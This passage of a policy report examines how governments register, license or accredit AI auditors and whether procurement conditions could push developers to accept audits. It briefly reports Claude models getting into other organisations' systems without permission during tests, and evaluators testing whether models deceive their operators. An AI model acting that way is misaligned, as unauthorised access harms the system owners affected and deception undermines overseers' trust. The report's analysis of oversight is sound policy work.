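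It also seems to matter whether officials treat an assessor's work as evidence or as the final decision. Under the SEC's rules, a rating automatically changed a broker's capital requirement, and no official had to check whether the rating made sense. FedRAMP has moved to asking assessors for findings and making the decision itself. That design looks better, although FedRAMP's results are too poorly measured to prove it.

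The programmes also differ in what the government can do when an assessor or a supplier falls short. CMS can move a hospital to state supervision while it makes repairs. The Pentagon had no such intermediate step for the thousands of contractors that would have missed the November deadline, and it chose to suspend the requirement for everyone. But states already have too few inspectors for new facilities, so CMS could hardly remove the Joint Commission from its list and ask states to take on nearly 3,000 more hospitals.

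CMMC ran into difficulties largely because the Pentagon set the date when contractors would need certificates before it knew whether enough firms could issue them or enough contractors could pass. Medicare began with an organisation that had been inspecting hospitals for years, and the first list of college accreditors also began with established organisations. A government without such an organisation could make the audits voluntary at first, publish the numbers of assessors, applicants and passes, and set the deadline once it is clear from those numbers that suppliers can meet it.

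## Which AI auditors exist, and which governments register or license them?

Many organisations could apply to be on a list of AI auditors, but there is little agreement on what the job is. Accountants, certifiers, specialist model testers and government institutes all examine AI, but they look for different things. Governments have only begun to accredit, register or license them. Singapore has a programme to accredit AI testers. California has ordered a register and a selective list but has opened neither. A bill in Congress would license the auditors of the largest developers.

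### Who audits AI now

#### Accounting and security firms

These firms have the longest record as auditors. They already examine companies' finances, cybersecurity and handling of personal data, under professional standards that, as Desai notes, took decades to establish. Some are extending this work to AI. For example, the AICPA (the American accountants' professional body) and the company AIUC have an offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations with tests of AI agents.

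These firms can judge whether a developer's controls exist and whether staff follow them. If a developer requires an executive to approve the results of biological weapons tests before it releases a model, an accountant can find the approval, check its date and interview the executive. Somebody else would have to judge whether the tests would have caught a dangerous model.

#### Certifiers

Certifiers check a company against a published standard. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It sets out what an AI management system must contain, such as an AI policy, named people responsible for it, risk assessments and regular internal audits. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, followed in 2025 and covers the certifiers themselves, including what their auditors must know about AI. National accreditation bodies can use it to decide which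 certifiers to approve. A way of vetting one kind of AI auditor already exists, although it mainly serves customers who want to know whether to trust a certificate.

The certificate applies to an organisation, and a certifier can issue one without testing how any model behaves. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, Desai's firm, had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The certificate was not necessarily wrong, since a company can follow sound procedures and still fail to foresee what a model will do. But a government that wanted assurance about the models themselves would need another kind of auditor.

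#### Specialist evaluators

A few small organisations test the models directly. METR, an American non-profit, measures how long and complex a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive the people who run them. These groups can judge what a model can do and how it behaves under pressure, but they have less experience checking a company's accounts, records and chain of command. They can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them.

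Their independence is also in dispute. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Ordinary independence rules would not settle this dispute, because they cover an auditor's financial and personal ties to its client, not its opinions. A government that excluded evaluators with strong views on AI risk would lose many of the people who know how to test for it, and a larger share of those left would have learned the work at an AI company.

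#### Government institutes

The United States and Britain both have public bodies that test advanced models. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Britain's is the AI Security Institute. Their advantage is in national security, where a proper test may require classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. They also don't depend on fees from the developers they test.

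According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at CAISSI, a supposedly independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This dependence on politicians would matter a good deal if CAISSI ever had to choose which private auditors go on a federal list. A president who disliked an auditor's findings or politics could easily let CAISSI know.

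#### How many there are

The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the country sold AI assurance, which covers testing, auditing and related services. Only 84 of them specialised in it. The United States has no comparable official count. In both countries, the number of firms that could competently audit how a frontier developer handles severe risks must be far smaller, because the work takes both technical and auditing skills.

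On paper, AI does better than one might expect on the test of whether established evaluators exist, because organisations have completed audits and the certifiers among them work to published standards. But evidence that the audits are accurate is lacking. None of the four groups has faced anything like Medicare's repeat inspections, so a government choosing among them would have to judge them by their methods, staff and reputation.

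### California

California has gone further than any other state in deciding who may audit AI. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on California's two 2026 laws, describes the laws together as creating a state licensing process for independent verification organisations (IVOs). This description does not clearly distinguish a register from a selective list.

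#### The register

California's AB 1405, which became Chapter 178 of the state's 2026 laws on 9 September, requires auditors to register from 2029 to carry out "covered AI audits". The term has a legal definition and may not cover every outside test of an AI system. According to the digest in CalMatters, each auditor will get a number and must display it on all its advertising. The public will be able to report misconduct through the register's website. The Government Operations Agency can then investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

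Registered auditors must also give the client a report with a signed statement that the audit complied with the law, and they may not punish employees for whistleblowing. They may not look for a job with a client during its audit, or accept an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

Earlier drafts would have barred an auditor from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The final digest describes only the ban on job-seeking during the audit and the general test of objectivity. The change makes it easier to recruit auditors from AI companies, where many of the experts work. It also lets an auditor start negotiating for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, and an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient.

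Licensed accountants and their firms can avoid some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, presumably because their profession already has its own. When the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back. This avoids duplicate regulation, but the board's expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge a complaint that an accountant's tests of a model were technically worthless.

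The Chamber of Commerce objected that a registry is premature when auditors have no standards to meet. The worry is reasonable, since customers could easily take a registration number in an advertisement as proof of skill. But a registry could still handle complaints and remove offenders before experts agree on how to test AI.

The timetable partly answers the Chamber. Earlier drafts would have opened the register in 2027. The deadline is now January 2029, a year after the agency must publish its criteria for designating IVOs. But the digest does not mention that registered auditors must meet those criteria.

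#### The selective list

SB 813 calls for criteria for designating IVOs by 1 January 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition, the Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups of interested parties to develop standards and procedures. These groups can draw on knowledge that the state lacks, but if AI companies hold many of the seats, they will help set the standards for their own auditors.

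From 2029 California could therefore have two public lists of AI auditors with very different meanings. An auditor that failed to win designation as an IVO could still appear on the register and advertise its registration number. The state could cheaply reduce confusion by showing in each register entry whether the auditor is also a designated IVO, and for what kinds of work.

### The FRONTIER Act

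The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal licence for AI auditors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July. The bill would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter requirements for larger companies.

A "large" developer is one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence" but not a licence.

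A "very large" developer is one that had more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period and spent at least $10 billion on AI. It would need both the yearly audit and continuous assessment by a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough. The added assessment matters because a developer could pass the yearly audit by following a weak framework.

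Very large developers would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. This precaution is sensible, and the Pentagon's cybersecurity programme would have benefited from a similar one. But a single licence would start the one-year period for every very large developer, and one small IVO could hardly take them all on in that time.

#### Winning and losing a licence

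An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan that explains:

- the tests and methods it would use
- how it would recommend fixes and check that developers made them
- how it would keep its methods up to date
- which subcontractors it would use
- what technical qualifications its staff have

The Under Secretary would then have to find that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Under Secretary would therefore have to judge whether an IVO's methods were good enough, and could also set minimum requirements for its assessments, whereas the Department of Education cannot set a pass mark for accreditors to apply to colleges.

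It is hard to judge whether mitigation is "acceptable". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a weapon. Mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. An evaluator can try to estimate the chance that a model will help someone attack a power grid, but weighing that chance against faster drug discovery is closer to a political judgment, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

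The bill also lists findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models that it verified have failed to achieve acceptable mitigation.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
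- It has failed to meet its other obligations.

The fourth ground would hold IVOs responsible for results, a responsibility college accreditors have mostly escaped. An IVO could keep its licence after such a failure only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer had not made them. IVOs would therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

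Officials might be reluctant to revoke an IVO's licence. The bill does not set a period in which a developer must replace an IVO that has lost its licence, or provide a public assessor to take over. If only two or three IVOs existed, removing one could leave some of the country's most important companies in breach of the law. The Department of Education faced a milder version of this problem with ACICS, and took six years to remove it permanently.

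#### Access and reports

To prevent developers from choosing what auditors see, the bill would require a very large developer to give its IVO prompt access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules to protect trade secrets and business information. The IVO would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report.

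The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would prevent the developer from presenting the findings selectively, which a company could do under FedRAMP's new rules. The table shows the deadlines that would follow.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| IVO's regular report | At least every six months |
| Developer tells the IVO how it will make the recommended fixes | 14 days after receiving the report |
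| IVO gives its opinion on those fixes | 7 days later |
| Developer reports to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version of the IVO's report | 30 days after receiving the report |
| IVO issues an extra report if an earlier favourable finding no longer holds | 7 days after it reaches that conclusion |
| IVO refers an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce | As soon as practicable, and within 72 hours |

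These rules suit AI better than a certificate that lasts for years. A developer can change a model several times between yearly audits, and the IVO would have to report any change that invalidated its earlier conclusion. After an urgent referral, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model.

The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, including one to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. If the Under Secretary regularly gave this work to a second IVO, it could become the equivalent of Medicare's repeat inspections, but the bill doesn't require the extra assessments to be regular or to be done by a different IVO.

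#### Immunity and the market

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over harm from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO carelessly passed a model that then caused a $2 billion cyberattack but injured nobody, the victims could not sue it.

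The case for immunity is that few firms would accept the work without it. One successful claim after a catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, and insurers have little history to price the risk from. But immunity also removes a reason to audit carefully. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to financial ones, which stake their reputations on each opinion, and recalls that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. An IVO could still lose its reputation and its licence, but it would not have to pay damages for its mistakes. A cap on damages would have preserved some of that financial incentive.

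The thresholds would also leave IVOs with very few potential clients, perhaps half a dozen at first. Credit rating agencies were most compromised in a market with similarly few clients. An IVO could pass the licensing test by having no investors or staff from the AI industry, yet earn nearly all its income from two AI companies.

The bill does provide a way to spot the problem, because GAO would report every year on how many licensed IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are from the industry. GAO would also recommend changes. Congress had no such regular report on college accreditors in the 1950s. With one, it might have noticed that trade schools lacked a listed accreditor.

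#### A legal duty, with no money attached

The bill would require a very large developer to hire an IVO even if it never sold anything to the government. The developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it failed to do so. The rest of the bill does not make any federal contract or grant depend on an IVO's approval.

The bill mentions government purchasing only in its section on state laws. That section would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas that include outside audits of catastrophic risk, and would probably override the Illinois audit requirement. It would still let states keep their own rules on the AI they buy. If the bill passed, a state could no longer order a developer to undergo such an audit, but it could apparently refuse to buy from a developer that had not had one, which would make the 1952 model one of the few options states had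 left.

The House referred the bill to committee. It is not law, and in late October the Transparency Coalition described federal rules for developers as still to come. Unless the House and Senate both pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### Illinois and Virginia

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 under SB 315. The law sets rules on the auditor's access to evidence and on keeping and publishing the results, but it does not create a list of auditors. Each developer will therefore choose its own, and a strict auditor may lose work to a lenient one. California's criteria for IVOs are due just as the Illinois requirement begins. Developers could voluntarily hire auditors that meet those criteria, but the first Illinois audits will probably start before California has designated any IVOs.

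Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology and science to study the licensing of independent verification organizations (IVOs) by an existing or new state agency, and to recommend a law. HB 797 itself does not name any auditors or require any audits. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Singapore and Britain

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme uses "accreditation" in the technical sense of approving the organisations that test AI systems. The country had already gained some experience of how testers work from a 2025 pilot, in which a government-backed foundation paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations to test their real generative AI applications.

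This order, with trial work before formal approval, is close to the one that the Pentagon's troubles support. Accredited testers appear to benefit mainly commercially, because Singapore has generally relied on voluntary testing and has not required AI developers to get outside audits.

Britain has been more cautious. In September 2025 its government published a *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in which it considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods and accrediting firms. The government favoured certifying or registering individuals in the long run but judged the field too immature to start at once. As a first step, it proposed that a group of experts write a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills AI auditors need. The roadmap names no approved auditors, and no contract or permission depends on it.

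Britain's choice of individuals over firms is worth other governments' attention. A firm's competence in a young field may depend on five or six people, and if they leave for a competitor, a list of approved firms will be out of date the next day. A list of individuals stays valid when people change employers, but it gives little indication of whether their employer lets them report bad news.

### The White House Accord

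Demand for auditors may arrive before any of these lists. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, not including Microsoft or Amazon, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement.

Mascellino describes four layers of control that each company should set up. Internal controls monitor what the company's frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved.

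This design is fairly good, especially because the auditor reports to a board committee as well as to the managers whose work it has checked. But the agreement creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The agreement also names no auditors, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an accounting firm, a certifier or a specialist evaluator.

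The companies agreed dates for the commitments on 3 December. Stan lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before the standards exist. They can use the time to plan, but some companies may ask them to help draft the standards, in which case they would later be judging their own work. Desai warned about this kind of conflict, and neither the Accord nor the December dates rule it out.

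The purpose of the audit has also become less clear. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, says the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An accountant could do much of the work of assessing controls, but monitoring model safety requires someone who can test models and has continuing access to them. The difference may just be loose wording in a press statement, but the companies have less than a month to hire someone and can choose the interpretation that suits them.

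Some auditors want the government to set rules. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), one of them argues that a credible market would protect firms that do the work properly from being undercut by those that don't. Undercutting is a real danger when buyers gain nothing from a tougher audit. The six companies could help by publishing whom they hired, what the auditor examined and what it found. The dated commitments do not require this, but it would give whoever compiles a future list some actual audits to judge applicants by.

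### No funding gate yet

None of the American or British schemes makes public money depend on approval by a listed AI auditor, and Singapore's does not appear to either. Federal agencies attach other terms to their AI contracts, but there is no federal list of AI auditors that a contract could cite.

| Scheme | Type | What it does, and when | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Selective list, kept by accreditation bodies | Sets requirements for certifiers, since 2025 | Customers' confidence in ISO/IEC 42001 certificates |
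| California AB 1405 | Register with the force of a licence | Opens by January 2029 | The right to sell or conduct covered AI audits |
| California SB 813 | Selective list | Criteria due by January 2028 | Reputation, and some weight as evidence in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Licence, with a duty to hire a licensed auditor | Bill in the House of Representatives | The right to assess very large developers as an IVO |
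| Illinois SB 315 | Duty to be audited, without a list | Yearly audits from 2028 | Large developers' compliance with state law |
| Virginia HB 797 | Study of licensing | Possible bill in early 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Selective list | Accredits testers | Apparently customers' confidence |
| British roadmap | Plan for certifying or registering individuals | Code of ethics and skills framework first | Nothing yet |
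| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge, without a list | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | The companies' own promise |

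## Would withholding federal money move AI developers?

The threat of losing federal sales would probably persuade a leading AI developer to pay for an audit. It is much less likely to persuade one to accept an audit that seriously delayed its products or changed how it runs its business, because the federal government is only a small part of the AI market. The threat would work better on contractors that get most of their income from government work. It could also affect developers indirectly if those contractors, the states and private customers began asking for audited models.

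### Student aid and procurement

With federal student aid, the student picks a college and the government helps pay for it without having agreed the price or inspected the teaching, so it needs somebody else to vouch for the college. In procurement, the government is the customer, so an agency can try out a model on its own work, negotiate the terms, and stop buying if the results disappoint. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, made a new agreement with OpenAI in September 2026. The agreement gives GSA protection against paying more than other customers, data on usage and savings, and a review after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026).

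A buyer with these powers has less need for a list of recognised auditors, but it cannot learn everything by using the product. Testing a chatbot will not reveal whether thieves could steal the underlying model, or what the developer does with unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine the whole company, using confidential information. It recommends that governments make such audits part of procurement, with the toughest requirements for health and defence. An agency could demand the same access in its own contract, but few agencies have the staff to use it, and developers would resent answering the same questions from each agency.

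An agency's interests as a customer are also narrower than the public's. A benefits office needs a model that reads claims correctly, and a model can do that well even if it would also help a stranger design a weapon.

Excluding an AI supplier can also hurt the agency that buys from it, because its staff may lose a tool they use every day. The Department of Education, by contrast, can carry on with its work after cutting off a college.

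### How much AI the government buys

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counted 1,743 federal contracts that mentioned AI in their descriptions and took effect between September 2023 and March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under them, or just under $3 billion a year. The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, and the Department of Defense accounted for 98.9 per cent of that potential value. A funding condition that exempted the department would therefore cover about 1 per cent of it.

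Other estimates differ widely. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* puts AI contract spending at $5.6 billion over those three years, or about $1.9 billion a year. Denford and colleagues found $675 million for January 2022 to September 2023, or about $400 million a year. Searching for "artificial intelligence" in contract descriptions misses AI features inside larger software deals, which may explain much of the gap. If the latest count missed as much, the true total could exceed $10 billion a year. Much of the money goes to contractors that build systems around other companies' models, so the developers receive only part of it.

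Anthropic reported run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a full year, of about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Even if it had received every dollar in the latest count of federal contracts, that money would have made up less than 4 per cent of this revenue. A leading developer might plausibly get 1 or 2 per cent of its revenue from the federal government, but that is a guess.

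AI developers would have more to lose if an audit condition covered everything they sell to the government. Federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). Google and Microsoft also sell agencies cloud services and office software, so they would risk more than a company that sells only models. But it would be hard to defend cutting off an agency's email because the company that provides it has an unaudited chatbot.

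#### Deals at nominal prices

Some of the best-known federal AI deals earn developers almost nothing. Google charges each agency $0.47 for Gemini. It has extended the offer to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). If all 441 federal agencies signed up, Google would collect about $207. The same deal gives agencies 20 per cent off Google's cloud services, which presumably bring in much more.

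GSA credits AI tools with $1.4 billion in savings for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. If GSA measured those savings against list prices, they give a rough idea of what the developers might earn without the discounts.

Other developers have begun to charge more realistic prices. Anthropic had offered Claude for $1 per user, but in October it agreed to sell usage at 40 per cent below its normal price (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI had already replaced its flat fee with usage-based pricing (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). OpenAI's 50 per cent discount lasts until the end of 2028. Under usage-based pricing, an agency's bill grows as its staff use the model more. Developers probably accepted nominal prices in the hope of such sales, so exclusion would threaten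 their future income more than their current income.

### When would a supplier accept the audit?

A supplier gains by accepting the gate if the profit at stake in federal sales exceeds the cost of the audit and its consequences:

*F × m > A + C*

*F* is the supplier's yearly federal sales, and *m* is the profit it would lose per dollar of lost sales. *A* is the yearly cost of the audit. *C* is the cost of the audit's consequences, such as fixing faults, delaying a product or revealing secrets to the auditor. *C* can be negative if a good result attracts private customers.

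The table applies this to a college and an AI developer. The developer's revenue is Anthropic's run rate, and the cost of accreditation is the average FREOPP cites, treated here as yearly. The other inputs are illustrative.

| | College | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 million | $81 billion |
| Share that depends on federal money | 60% | 1% |
| Federal money at stake (*F*) | $30 million | $810 million |
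| Profit lost per dollar of lost sales (*m*) | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| Profit at stake (*F × m*) | $9 million | $324 million |
| Cost of accreditation or audit (*A*) | $300,000 | $10 million |
| Largest consequences it would accept (*C*) | $8.7 million | $314 million |
| Lost sales that would cost that much | 212 days' revenue | 3.5 days' revenue |

The fee hardly matters in either case. The developer could pay $10 million for an annual audit and still be far better off keeping its federal customers. But if the audit delayed a new model long enough to cost the developer three and a half days' worth of sales, it would do better to give those customers up. The college, by contrast, would accept demands that cost it seven months' revenue.

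The result depends heavily on the federal share. At 5 per cent, the developer would tolerate losing about 18 days' sales. A developer that expected federal sales to grow quickly would accept a larger loss than this year's figures suggest, but a rich developer has the money to wait for the government to change its mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds on hand at $131 billion.

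### Pressure through other buyers

The most direct way to influence a developer that cares little about its own federal sales is through contractors. Many contractors earn most of their income from the government and could not give it up. If their contracts required audited models, they would ask developers for proof of an audit and switch models if they didn't get it. Large developers would notice the lost business only if several big contractors switched.

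GSA's new AI clause already passes some terms down the supply chain by binding subcontractors that handle government data. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which supplies software that runs other companies' models, objected to an earlier draft that would have made it responsible for models it doesn't control. An audit certificate could ease this problem, because a contractor could rely on it instead of vouching for the model.

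Federal terms can spread to the states too. State, local and tribal governments can use the OpenAI agreement, and they can buy directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. States can also adopt contracts negotiated by other states, through cooperative purchasing. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) found that 77 per cent of provisions in AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah were boilerplate and only 2.4 per cent dealt with fairness and accountability, leaving little that would compete with a federal audit requirement. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so a new federal standard could take years to reach them.

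Insurers could add pressure by charging unaudited developers more or refusing to cover them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require frontier developers that sell to them to hold explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then want evidence of how well a developer manages those risks, which an audit could supply. But coverage for the worst risks may not be available at any price. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

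Private customers probably matter most, because they provide most of the revenue. A bank that sees the government reject a supplier may worry about its own regulators or federal contracts. Losing 5 per cent of its sales this way would cost Anthropic about $4 billion a year, five times the federal sales in the example above. But a missing audit certificate would alarm customers less than an official finding that a company threatens national security, which is what Anthropic faced in 2026.

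### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused because those purposes would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he was ordering all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

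Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August, a federal district court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Nolan adds that the court found it violated the company's First Amendment right to free speech. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation by two votes to one. Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had made parallel designations under two different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November. The appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November.

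A supplier can therefore refuse federal terms even when the government responds with its harshest measures. Anthropic's revenue kept growing during the dispute, rising 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*), and the company was profitable on an adjusted basis (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but losing federal business evidently did not threaten the company's survival.

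Anthropic seems to have feared the indirect effects. It told investors that government actions could cause lost revenue and disruption, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts, even if Anthropic won in court. Companies warn investors about even unlikely risks, so the warning doesn't show that many customers have left.

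The exclusion was also incomplete, because agencies that wanted Claude found a way to keep buying it. In May, Denford and colleagues wrote that the designation had effectively ended the government's work with Anthropic, even outside the Pentagon. But by late October, GSA was advertising discounted access to Claude for federal agencies, and Wilkinson described the company's relations with other parts of the government as apparently solid.

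The dispute also suggests how officials might misuse a funding gate. It began with a disagreement over what the government could do with Claude, and no auditor had failed the model. Under a gate, officials who wanted to punish a developer could pressure its auditor or delay the auditor's recognition. Outsiders would see only a missing certificate, and the developer might struggle to prove retaliation. Requiring officials to publish reasons for every refusal would help, but they could still find a respectable reason.

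### Where a gate could be attached

The government could make federal money conditional on an audit at several points. The table shows who controls each one and whether Congress would have to act. The answers about Congress are judgments, because no court has considered a funding condition of this kind for AI.

| Place | Who could add the gate | Would Congress have to act? | Whom it would affect |
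|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Acquisition Regulation | The FAR Council | Probably not, for AI that agencies buy | Suppliers to nearly all executive agencies |
| Defence acquisition rules | Department of Defense | Probably not | Suppliers of most federal AI by value |
| GSA's AI clause | GSA | Not for GSA's own contracts | Suppliers that sell through GSA |
| Budget office memorandum | Office of Management and Budget | No | Agencies, which pass the terms to suppliers |
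| Grants | The agency that awards them, within its legal powers | Often | Universities, states and school districts that buy AI |
| Health payments | CMS, within its legal powers | Probably | Hospitals and doctors that use AI |

#### The acquisition regulations

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most purchases by executive agencies. It is written by the FAR Council, which represents the Pentagon, GSA, NASA and the White House's procurement policy office. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports calls for the Council to act on AI and notes that no acquisition rule yet governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

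The Council could act quickly. In its current overhaul of the FAR, it issues model text that agencies adopt through "class deviations", which let them depart from the existing regulation for a whole category of contracts. Examples include HHS's *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2* and the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), which replaces the rules on information security and supply chains. An audit requirement would fit well in Part 40. The Pentagon could add one to its own rules without waiting for civilian agencies, and that would cover nearly all the potential contract value.

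The executive branch has broad but limited power to set terms for what it buys. Several federal appeals courts ruled against a 2021 order requiring contractors' staff to get Covid-19 vaccines, because they thought it probably exceeded the president's authority over procurement. A rule that agencies may buy only audited models would be easier to defend than one requiring every supplier to have its whole business audited.

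#### GSA's AI clause

GSA's clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. GSA issued it as a class deviation and must take public comments before making it a permanent regulation. The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is an important feature, and the model handles government data. It exempts a contractor's purely internal use of AI. Alston & Bird list the contracts GSA had in mind, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated offers used across the government.

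The clause relies heavily on the government's powers as a customer. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes its main terms:

- The government may run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty.
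- The contractor must report within seven days any change that significantly increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance.

Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must report a serious violation of the clause within 72 hours and keep evidence that they checked their subcontractors. GSA could make funding conditional on an audit by also requiring contractors to hold a current certificate from a listed auditor. The auditor could also use the seven-day notices to decide whether a change called for a new examination.

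A GSA audit requirement would have gaps. GSA lets contracting officers decide whether to add new terms to existing contracts, so older contracts could remain exempt for years. Companies also warned GSA that they might sell to agencies through other channels if its terms were too burdensome. Palantir argued that GSA had no authority to issue a government-wide rule. That objection would be weaker against a requirement limited to GSA's own contracts, but agencies could avoid such a requirement by buying elsewhere.

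#### Budget office memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies how to manage their spending, and its memorandum M-25-22 covers the purchase of AI. GSA's first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), took its definition of "American AI systems" from that memorandum. OMB could instruct agencies to buy only models that a listed auditor had examined. The instruction would bind the agencies, which would then have to write the requirement into their contracts.

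The administration has already imposed a condition on AI purchases in a similar way, through a 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman as saying the requirement proved technically and contractually unworkable. GSA removed most of the phrase from its final clause, but contractors may still have to supply documents on the subject. A president can create such a condition without Congress, so the next president can remove it just as easily. M-25-22 replaced a Biden administration memorandum from the previous year. Auditors would hesitate to hire and train staff for a market that might disappear after an election.

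#### Grants and health payments

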